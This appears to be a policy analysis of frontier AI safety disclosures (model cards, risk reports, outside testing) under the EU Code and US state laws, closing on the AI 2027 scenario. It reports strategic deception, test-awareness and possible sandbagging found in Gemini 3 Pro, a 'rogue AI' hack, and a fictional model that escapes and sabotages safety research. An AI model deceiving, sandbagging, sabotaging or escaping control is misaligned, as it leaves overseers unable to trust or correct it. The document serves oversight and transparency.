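Google published Argon's model card 13 days after announcing the model, but the card may not have been late. The Code's deadlines for Model Reports depend on when a model goes on the market, not when it is announced. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described the model as "rolling out soon". Google published the card on the same day as a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), and customers may not have had the model much earlier.

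The xAI entry is the oldest, and the company may have released a newer flagship since. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, then reports tests of capabilities in CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. xAI ran these tests under its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, dated 2025. This framework therefore seems to have replaced the Risk Management Framework of August 2025, which did not list manipulation among its main risks.

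For Anthropic, this section has to rely on the company's general description of its system cards. Anthropic says it publishes a card with each new model family, covering capabilities, known limitations, potential risks, training, the results of safety tests, "and more". Safeguards are not on the list, though "and more" could include them. If a card did leave them out, Anthropic would need another document to meet the minimum in Measure 10.2. Its Risk Reports could meet that need because they cover the safeguards in use.

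### OpenAI's system cards and an outside test

The public summary of OpenAI's Framework sets out tiers but omits which of them OpenAI's models have reached, which the system card includes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the card lists both models as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, and only Astra as High for AI self-improvement.

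The cyber rating means that OpenAI's Framework needs another cyber tier, because Critical matches the highest tier in the public summary. By November OpenAI was selling two models with this rating, one of them meant for everyday work, and the latest known summary still had three tiers. The full Framework may contain a fourth, but readers have to compare the two public documents to see that the summary lacks one.

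OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has sections on threat modelling (working out how someone could use the model to do harm) and on internal deployment. The Code does not require a summary to cover either topic.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the previous flagship, shows how long these documents have become. The assessment under the Preparedness Framework, the part closest to a Model Report, starts on page 71. The preceding sections test how the model handles harmful requests, whether it deceives users, whether it respects restrictions, and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. The headings name two of the outside evaluators: the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

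OpenAI publicly corrected that card six days after publishing it. In a new changelog entry, it explained which alignment tests it had built only after training the model and clarified how one test, a "honeypot" that offers the model a tempting but forbidden shortcut, related to the Hugging Face incident. It also warned that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. The Code requires a changelog for the Framework but not for the public summary of a Model Report, so OpenAI did more than the Code would have required.

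However, long cards take more effort to read. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews many of them, wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that much of the card has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks "exactly the way you would expect". He tried to skip those parts. Many readers know the cards only through reviews like his, so a short official summary would be useful to them even though the full card is public.

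The clearest account of how well one of GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards worked comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation outside OpenAI, which published *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) on 2 December. SecureBio had access to the model from 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

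Protection against biological misuse has two layers. The model is trained to refuse, and separate classifiers monitor the conversation and block what the model fails to refuse. SecureBio tested versions with different combinations of these layers. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading screening, and it refused less often than earlier OpenAI models tested the same way. Versions with all the public product's safeguards refused every time, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the fault. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request on this task even without the classifiers.

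Outside testing is meant to produce findings like this one, but a summary could lawfully omit them. The public has this finding because the evaluator was free to publish it, with its dates and a full technical report.

### Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro

Google publishes a long report on some of its flagship models in addition to the model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) has 25 pages and came out with the model in November 2025. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of its critical capability levels and was acceptable to release. Google could probably have satisfied Measure 10.2 by stating that conclusion in a sentence for each risk and adding a paragraph on safeguards, but this would have left out the detail in the other twenty-odd pages.

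For example, Google tested Gemini 3 Pro's cyber capabilities with two sets of challenges, both developed with an outside partner. The first set tests single steps of an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges, while Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. The second set simulates whole attacks in several stages, and the model completed none of the 13. Google concluded that the model had passed the alert threshold but had not reached the critical level. A summary that said only "not reached" would have been accurate, but it would have left out that the score on the hardest challenges had almost doubled in one generation.

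According to the report, Google counted a challenge as solved if Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in at least one of 75 attempts. This standard is sensible because an attacker can also try many times. In two of the eleven cases, the model found unintended shortcuts. Google still counted these because its experts thought the model could probably have solved the challenges without the shortcuts.

Gemini 3 Pro's result on CBRN weapons would have been misleading on its own, because someone comparing it only with the result for an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, would conclude that the danger had fallen. Deep Think had passed the alert threshold, and Google was at first unable to rule out that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did not pass the alert threshold, but Google had changed its method in the meantime. It now judges the additional harm a model can be expected to cause in the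 real world, rather than mainly its capability. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on questions about planning the cloning of DNA, and about as well on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. Google believes the new method is better, and it may be.

Google's other evidence on CBRN is mixed. Outside testers found that the model could save time for people with technical training but was of little use to others and sometimes made them do worse. On nuclear questions, its answers were mostly accurate and actionable but contained little that was not already on the web. Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did real laboratory work with or without help from language models. The trial used an older Gemini model, and Google doesn't give the figures.

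To test for harmful manipulation, Google ran an experiment with 610 people. Some talked to a chatbot that Google had instructed to persuade them and supplied with manipulative techniques, while others read flashcards with arguments on the same topic. Google then measured whether their opinions had changed and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. The chatbot had more effect than the flashcards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more effective. OpenAI publishes no tiers for this risk, so Google's experiment is useful evidence that a company can measure at least part of it before release.

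The least flattering findings concern loss of control. Outside evaluators found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google responds that the model is not capable enough for this to matter much, since it solved 3 of 11 tests of whether it understands its own situation and 1 of 4 tests of acting without being noticed. Google also found transcripts in which the model identified its environment as artificial. It found no sign that the model had deliberately underperformed, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside one, so the test results are somewhat less reassuring. Google acknowledges that it has no explicit criteria yet for how much of this risk is acceptable.

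This much detail also lets readers find mistakes, including two that don't affect the conclusion. Google writes that it raised the number of attempts for newer models, but lists 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75 for Gemini 3 Pro. It mentions five stealth tests in one place and four in others.

### What Google left out

Some of the omissions concern how Google gets from a test result to a verdict. Google doesn't publish the score at which a model would pass an alert threshold or a critical level. For cyber attacks, experts judge the results, so a reader can't tell how many of the 13 simulated attacks the model would have had to solve to change the outcome. Google also decided which CBRN scenarios mattered most by estimating how much harm they could cause, but it didn't publish the estimates.

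The description of safeguards is thin. Google lists measures that "may include" filters on users' requests and training the model to give safe answers. It explains fairly well which cyber requests the model should answer. For instance, the model may discuss a published flaw but should not give concrete help with an attack. Google also writes that internal and external teams keep trying to break through the safeguards, but it doesn't report how often they succeed. The part on security against theft only lists standard practices.

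Google also does not name the outside testers. After reading the Gemini 3 documents, Mowshowitz objected that publicly named testers could at least have confirmed the basic facts at release. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra supports this objection, because it lets readers check who did the test, for how long and on which version. Google does disclose that the outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro used an earlier version, which it considered similar to the final one.

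A full Model Report has 13 main items, and the table sets Google's public report against them.

| Item in a full Model Report | Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|
| Results of the risk assessment, including whether the risks are acceptable | Present |
| Safety and security measures in place | Present, in general terms |
| Individual test scores and how the company obtained them | Present for most tests |
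| Detailed justification and safety margins | Partial: reasons for each risk, but not the size of the margin |
| Estimates of probability and severity | Partial: one outside rating, "moderate", for radiological and nuclear misuse |
| Reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers | Partial: findings in Google's words, without names |
| Architecture, training method and training data | Partial: only how Google trained the model's reasoning |
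| Intended behaviour, including the system prompt | Partial: which requests the model should refuse |
| Technical advances that change the wider picture of risk | Partial: whether people can still follow the model's reasoning |
| Conditions under which the justification would no longer hold | Absent |
| Random samples of inputs and outputs | Absent: Google chose the excerpts |
| Which attackers the security measures should stop | Absent |
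| Development plans for the next six months | Absent |

Three items are present, six are partly present and four are missing. Only the first two items were required, so Google went well beyond the minimum. Of the missing items, development plans are an obvious trade secret, and a list of the attackers that Google can't stop would help those attackers. It is harder to excuse leaving out the conditions under which the justification would fail. Outsiders could use them to know what to watch for, and it isn't clear how publishing them would harm security or business.

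Google never mentions the Code in the report. It refers once to its "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes", which is the language of the AI Act, but elsewhere it writes of "severe" risk.

### The longer report on Gemini 4 Argon

The successor's title, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026), is much closer to the Code's term, "Safety and Security Model Report". That may be a coincidence, but the contents are also closer to what the Code specifies. The report has more than 90 pages, compared with 25 for Gemini 3 Pro.

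Much of the growth is in areas where the earlier report was weak. Google's report now has separate sections on whether its safeguards cover the right requests and on how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. Both sections address cyber attacks and chemical and biological harm. Another section describes "AI control", which means monitoring and restricting a model in case it works against its developers. The assessment of loss of control lists key assumptions. If Google also explains there what would follow if an assumption were false, the list would come close to providing the missing conditions in the table above.

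Some signatories state findings in their headings. Google, for example, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but adds that AI has begun to automate some parts of the work while people remain involved. This is relevant to the critical levels for AI research in Google's framework, and few outsiders could have worked it out on their own.

Google does not publish such a report for every flagship model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks as of February 2026, but in July the only safety report on Google's framework page was for that model's predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro.

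### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic describes its models in system cards and discusses the risks of its AI systems as a whole in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. According to Anthropic, the Risk Reports cover threat models, the safeguards in use and the overall level of risk, as well as model capabilities. They also give the company's decisions on whether to continue developing and deploying its systems given those risks.

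That last part, the account of why Anthropic decided to carry on, resembles the justification at the centre of a Model Report. A public summary only has to give the conclusion of that justification, so including the account would exceed the minimum. It is also the part most useful to anyone who wants to disagree with the company.

The Risk Reports also go beyond the Code by addressing development as well as deployment, so they can cover a model that Anthropic uses only internally. The Code requires neither a Model Report nor a summary for such a model. These requirements also leave out incidents during testing, like those the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about in 2026. A regular report on all of a company's systems is a better place to describe such incidents than a card published with a product.

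Anthropic publishes reports at least as often as the Code requires updates for the regulator, which is every six months. But a report published on a fixed schedule may come months after a model's launch, so anyone who wants to know about a new model on the day it appears still depends on the system card.

Anthropic shares the reports with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect board members. It also describes the reports as "subject to review by independent external parties". This is stronger outside scrutiny than model testing, because a reviewer can question the company's reasoning as well as its results. The phrase does not specify how often these reviews happen, who chooses the reviewers or whether Anthropic publishes what they write. Anthropic's transparency page names the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center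 for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR as organisations that have tested its models, but not as reviewers of these reports.

A larger omission could be that the Risk Reports leave out two of the Code's four specified risks, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The reports appear to belong to Anthropic's voluntary policy, which leaves those two risks to the separate compliance framework. Unless Anthropic includes them in the Risk Reports anyway, readers will have to look for them in the system cards.

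### How outsiders have assessed the disclosures

Independent comparisons of these documents mostly record what a company has disclosed, without measuring the quality of what was disclosed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists which dangerous capabilities each company's published tests cover, what the company discloses about its methods, and in some cases whether the tests lead to a classification under its safety framework.

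For Google's cyber tests, the institute could list, with page numbers, the four skills tested, the tools the model had and the results used for comparison. For another company, it found a list of the attacks the tests were meant to cover and general references to threat modelling and building challenges. The institute entered "Yes" for both. A company can therefore appear to have disclosed its testing even if a reader would learn very little from the disclosure, and counting the "Yes" entries would overstate how similar the companies are. The comparison dates from November 2025, before any of the models in the table of flagships.

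*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on a personal website, applies a more demanding standard to system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic, Google's two documents on Gemini 3 Pro and a report by Meta. An outsider should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards and the risk that remains. Where the reasoning can't be followed, the reader has only a summary of the company's judgement. The method produces no scores, but it is close to what a reader of a Model Report summary needs.

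Google's cyber results for Gemini 3 Pro pass the first step, because a reader can follow why Google placed the model between the two thresholds after it completed 11 of 12 single tasks and none of 13 full attacks. The second step is weaker. Google writes that its safeguards "substantially reduce the risk posed", but gives no test result to support this. The third step can't be followed, since Google describes the remaining risk only by calling the model acceptable. The Argon report's sections on jailbreaks probably fix the weakness at the second step. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, together with SecureBio's report, is better on one narrow point, because SecureBio tested the safeguards with and without each layer.

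### Late and missing model cards in 2025

Before the Code took effect, publication was less regular, even at the largest companies. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model yet. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not published a model card for it by 9 April. Critics said this broke promises Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024, but no authority could enforce those promises.

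The card that followed had six pages, and an expert on AI governance called it "meager", according to Fortune. Google replied that it would publish a fuller report once for each family of models. According to the 9 May version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), that report would come after the whole 2.5 series had become generally available. The expert worried that versions of a model adapted for coding or cybersecurity would then have no published tests of their own, although these can behave quite differently from the original.

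Other companies had gaps too. In the same spring, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". The date on xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is 20 August 2025, although xAI had launched the model in July. (The date is that of the last update, so an earlier version may have existed.)

OpenAI's reason resembles the Code's exemption for similarly safe or safer models, but under the Code the company would have to compare GPT-4.1 with a reference model for each risk and justify the result to the AI Office. Google's rule of one report per family would not meet the Code's requirements for reporting to the AI Office, which must normally receive a Model Report for each model around its release. A delay in publication like the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro would not clearly breach the Code, though, because Measure 10.2 sets no deadline.

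## How much of this publication is due to the Code

Most of what signatories publish would probably exist without the Code. The large developers were already publishing safety frameworks and system cards before it took effect. Since 1 January 2026, California has also required the largest of them to publish both, regardless of whether publication is necessary. The Code's influence is easier to see in what the documents cover than in whether they exist. The Code may also be the only rule that calls for public risk information about many of Anthropic's 2026 models, which used too little computation to fall under California's rules for individual models.

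### What companies had already promised and published

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the promises in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Meta among the 16. The British government's page of the same title (2024) records that more companies had joined by 7 February 2025.

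The Seoul text includes much of what later appeared in the Code's Measure 1.1. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and describe the safeguards that would keep risk below them. They also agreed to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in assessing risk, and to publicly report what their models can and can't do.

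The Seoul commitments let companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The Code's first draft, six months later, used the same phrase for what companies could redact, so the drafters seem to have started from a promise the companies had already made. Providers objected, correctly, that publishing Model Reports went beyond the AI Act, but they had already accepted a broad duty of openness in Seoul. The final Code is weaker than the Seoul text in one respect, because it lets a company remove commercial information without weighing the benefit to society.

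The dates fit the Seoul promise well. Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the promise's deadline. Google had published its own in the month of the Seoul summit, and OpenAI and Anthropic had done so in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon could have been partly anticipating the Code, whose first draft was then three months old, but the deadline is a simpler explanation.

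In the July 2025 version of their study, Lily Stelling and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, such as frameworks and model cards, for passages matching each of the Code's safety and security measures. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They did not present this as a test of compliance, and a relevant passage may be only a vague promise. But because the documents were public, each match also shows that a company disclosed something before the Code took effect.

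The California and New York legislatures reached a similar view. California's found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as a best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. New York's later adopted nearly the same finding. The late and missing model cards of spring 2025 support the finding that reporting was inconsistent. Voluntary practice explains why the documents exist, but it did not ensure that companies published them on time.

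### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, eight weeks after the EU duties took effect. It applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Act imposes two main duties to publish (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

The first is a framework, which a developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish on its website and comply with. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, internal governance, the security of unreleased models, and risks from the company's own use of its models. The company must review it at least once a year. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification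 within 30 days.

The second duty is to publish a transparency report by the time the company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers above the revenue line must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information is enough, so the law mostly made an existing type of document compulsory.

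Both duties are stricter than Measure 10.2. A Californian company can't argue that publication is unnecessary, and there is no exemption for a model similar to an earlier one. The law also sets deadlines, which Measure 10.2 does not. A company may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Under the Code, a company can remove material without saying so. Breaking the Californian law can bring civil penalties, whereas the European Commission would have to build a case under Article 55 to fine a company for a missing summary.

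The law covers a narrower range of risks. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition does not cover harmful manipulation of public opinion or risks to fundamental rights.

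Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and these are exempt from public records requests. Developers must report serious incidents to the same office within 15 days, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. This is probably one reason why the law did not cover OpenAI's 2026 hack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this omission a mistake. The Californian incident rules therefore can't explain why OpenAI disclosed the hack publicly.

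### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains. The amendment in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies most of California's wording, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, the transparency reports and the rules on redaction. Its requirements for the framework are somewhat stricter, because a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while in California it must describe only how it "approaches" each one. Companies must report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but those reports stay confidential too.

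A company that already publishes enough to comply with California's law will not have to change much for New York's. The Illinois law, SB 315, could make a larger difference. It requires published frameworks, transparency reports before release and annual independent audits, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

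The auditor will check whether a company has complied with the law's framework requirements, and must have no financial interest in the company. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. Measure 10.2 does not require this.

The table compares the Code with the two state laws whose thresholds match.

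| | The Code, Measure 10.2 | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 in California, 1 January 2027 in New York |
| Models | Presumed to carry systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Companies | Signatories, whatever their revenue | All frontier developers for basic facts; those above $500 million in revenue for frameworks and risk summaries |
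| Test of necessity | Yes | No |
| Exemption for similar models | Yes | No |
| Deadline for model documents | None | On or before release |
| Harmful manipulation | Included | Not included |
| Redactions | No explanation needed | The company describes and justifies them |

### The Claude models below California's threshold

Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported this in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that developers slow down at agreed levels of a training measure. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports the same finding from his post. Until then, the difference between 10^25 and 10^26 had looked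 minor because people assumed that every leading model was well above both.

California counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the model is not a frontier model. If the company then uses another 2 × 10^25 to improve the same model, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model.

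Anthropic's figure apparently includes the later stages; leaving them out could have made it misleading. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on Twitter that they are included, and quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models used "considerably less".

California's law requires a company to publish a transparency report when it deploys a "frontier model". A model below the threshold is not a frontier model, however capable it is, so the law as worded does not require a report for it. New York defines the term the same way. In California, reporting a serious incident that involves a model below the threshold is "encouraged, but not required".

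Anthropic itself is still covered, because its revenue is well above the threshold and one model above 10^26 is enough to make it a frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the LessWrong post, guessed that the Mythos and Fable models were above 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too, while several earlier Opus models were below it. If he is right, Anthropic must publish a framework, and a report on each of its flagship models. But California's framework duty covers only a company's frontier models, so Anthropic could lawfully leave the smaller ones out of its framework as well.

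In the EU, the Code covers any of these models above 10^25 operations, so Anthropic must publish a summary if Measure 10.2's condition holds. In that case, the Code is the only one of the European and American rules compared here that calls for public information about the model's risks. This is the clearest example of the Code going further than American law.

A smaller model released after a stronger one may count as similarly safe or safer. If it does, the Code requires no summary and California requires no report, so Anthropic could lawfully publish nothing about the smaller model's risks. This exemption would not cover models that set new records.

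Anthropic publishes a system card for each new model family. California's model-level duty doesn't apply to models trained with less than 10^26 operations, so it can't be the reason for publication in those cases. The remaining explanations are habit, the Code, and perhaps the convenience of treating all models alike. Habit has the most support, because Anthropic attributes its system cards to voluntary commitments such as those made in Seoul. OpenAI and Google don't seem to have made comparable statements, so it is unclear how many of their model reports are also published out of habit.

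California may change its threshold. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, considering, among other things, international thresholds and whether outsiders can verify which models are covered. Outsiders currently can't verify this, and they know whether the Claude models are covered only because Anthropic chose to mention it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, also says California still has to settle which companies the law should cover.

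A lower threshold would meet opposition. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 operations because it could impose costs on smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put the leading models at about 10^27. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, weaken his point about the leading models but not his point about costs. Combining a threshold of 10^25 with California's revenue threshold would address both points, since it would include the Claude models and still spare small companies the heavier duties.

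### Meta and Mistral

A large developer can publish both a safety framework and a safety report without signing the Code, as Meta has done. If the Code were the main cause of publication, a company that refused it should publish noticeably less. Before refusing the Code, Meta had signed the Seoul commitments and published its framework in February 2025, and METR's December 2025 survey counted it among twelve companies with a published policy. Its safety report is detailed enough for the essay on safety claims to analyse alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards.

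California's law probably requires Meta to keep publishing its framework. Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, and it has very likely trained or started training a model above 10^26 operations, though Kaplan's figures make this less certain. Meta published its framework before the law was passed, so the law explains at most why Meta can't withdraw it now. Two other companies among METR's twelve, Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi, also signed the Seoul commitments but never signed the Code.

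Mistral, by contrast, signed the whole Code but may fall outside the main Californian duties if its revenue in the previous year was below $500 million, or outside the law altogether if it has not trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Any framework it published now would be the best available evidence that the Code works by itself, but none is known. Mistral had also promised in Seoul to publish a framework, but neither that voluntary promise nor signing the Code appears to have produced one by the end of 2025.

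Possible innocent explanations are that Mistral has no model that carries systemic risk, or that all its models qualify as similarly safe or safer, which would exempt its Framework from publication too.

Together the two cases suggest that signing the Code is neither necessary nor sufficient for publication. They can't show how much the Code adds for a company that already publishes. The comparison has only one company on each side, because the other six leading signatories are all large American companies that probably come under both sets of rules. Meta and Mistral also differ in much more than their position on the Code. Meta could be matching what its rivals publish, in which case the Code may have affected it indirectly.

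### Before and after August 2025

Comparing what each company published before and after the Code applied avoids some of these problems, but the Code's effect overlaps with that of California's law. The Code applied for only five months before it had an American counterpart, and during the last three of those months companies knew the California law was coming. The Code's effect is easiest to isolate in the eight weeks before 29 September 2025, when that law was signed.

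xAI's Risk Management Framework and the surviving version of its Grok 4 card are both dated 20 August 2025, 18 days after the EU duties began. This is the best timing evidence for the Code, but it is not strong. Grok 4 was already on the market in July, so xAI had until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, and the company still owed the public the framework it had promised in Seoul. Google's 25-page report on Gemini 3 Pro came out in November, after a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring. The Code may have encouraged the longer report, though Google had also had months of criticism for the short one.

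The timing of Anthropic's compliance framework suggests that it was a response to California's law rather than the EU's rules. Anthropic published it on 19 December 2025, four and a half months after the EU duties began but 13 days before the Californian ones did. (New York's governor happened to sign the first version of the RAISE Act on the same day.) OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework came out in May 2026, after both sets of duties had begun. The latest known frameworks from Microsoft and Amazon date from February 2025, so neither law has visibly changed them.

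The wording of the documents is better evidence of the Code's influence than their dates, because the Code and California's SB 53 have different rules. OpenAI published the only document that a leading signatory presents as a summary under the Code. Its definition of systemic risk, with thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion, comes from SB 53, as does its promise to publish a changelog within 30 days of a material update.

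Of everything the companies have published, their coverage of harmful manipulation is the most likely to be due to the Code. The Code requires every signatory to examine this risk, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk omits it and New York did not require companies to cover it either. xAI and Anthropic left manipulation out of their lists of main risks in 2025 but covered it in 2026. Google and OpenAI also address it, though OpenAI only briefly. All four companies took it up in public documents within about a year of the Code. Some of this work might have appeared anyway, since researchers were studying persuasion by AI long before.

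## What the authors of AI 2027 ask developers to disclose

The Code and California's law both tie a company's report on a model to the model's release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is more worried about the months before release, when a company may be using a model the public doesn't know about. His team at the AI Futures Project, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a nonprofit research foundation, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which this kind of secrecy has very bad consequences.

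In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month forecast of how AI could overtake people at every mental task by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

### Secrecy in the scenario

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented American company a few months ahead of its rivals. In January 2027 its safety team finds that a new model, Agent-2, might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it escaped. OpenBrain decides not to release the model, partly as a precaution and partly because it would rather use Agent-2 for its own research. The only people who know what Agent-2 can do are the team working on it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and the Chinese spies inside the company.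 China steals the model in February.

The next model, Agent-3, stays inside the company too. OpenBrain had promised to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counted only external deployment, so the institute learns nothing. Some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or influence because those in charge fear they might become whistleblowers.

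The public learns of some progress in July, when OpenBrain announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI) and releases a smaller version of Agent-3, which outside evaluators have had for a week. But OpenBrain keeps its strongest models secret. In September researchers find signs that the newest one, Agent-4, is working against the company. For example, Agent-4 does better on some safety research when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. The researchers describe the signs in an internal memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times*. The public therefore first hears of Agent-4 in October, nine months after OpenBrain began hiding its best models. Congress issues subpoenas, and allied governments are angry to discover that they have seen only obsolete models.

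The story then splits into two endings, one where OpenBrain slows down and one where it keeps racing. The authors prefer slowing down but write that they don't endorse many of the choices in either ending. The scenario therefore shows what they fear, and they make their requests to companies in other texts.

AI 2027 is a story, so it can't show that a real company would behave like OpenBrain. In perhaps the closest real case, the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. The detail about the British institute is more persuasive than the rest of the story because it requires neither superhuman AI nor an obvious lie. A promise that applies only to released models does not cover a model the company keeps for itself, and neither does the Code's duty to write a Model Report.

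### The four proposals of 2024

Kokotajlo had begun asking for more disclosure before the scenario came out. In October 2024 he and Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who is not an author of *AI 2027*, set out four measures in Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed a few weeks earlier, but they agreed that the public knew too little about what the leading companies were building.

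Ball and Kokotajlo argued that the most advanced research increasingly happens inside a few companies, which rarely publish it. People who don't know what exists can't sensibly decide whether to regulate it, and might pass harmful laws or do nothing when they should act. The two also feared that a company could build a system of world-changing power with only its own staff and a few senior officials knowing, which they considered incompatible with a republican form of government. They chose transparency because they expected it to have fewer drawbacks than other kinds of regulation and to win wider support. Each measure could be a law or a voluntary commitment, and each would be useful without the others.

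Under the first measure, a company would inform the public when it first observes that a model has a major new capability. The company's safety plan would determine what counts as major. The company would reveal only that the capability exists and could keep its methods secret. The US government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. If a developer found in March that an unreleased model could carry out complex cyber attacks on its own, the public would hear about it in March, even if the product came out in September.

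This measure relies heavily on the company's safety plan. The vaguer the plan's thresholds, the longer the company can put off deciding that a model has reached one. Outsiders also couldn't question a company that stayed anonymous.

The second measure covers the document that sets out the goals and principles a company trains its model to follow. Anthropic had already published the constitution it uses for this purpose, and OpenAI its Model Spec. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted every developer to write such a document and share it with the public, though they set no deadline. They gave three reasons:

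- Users could tell whether a model's odd behaviour was intended, and researchers could collect the unintended cases and study them.
- Outsiders would spot problems in the document quickly, much as programmers find flaws in open-source code.
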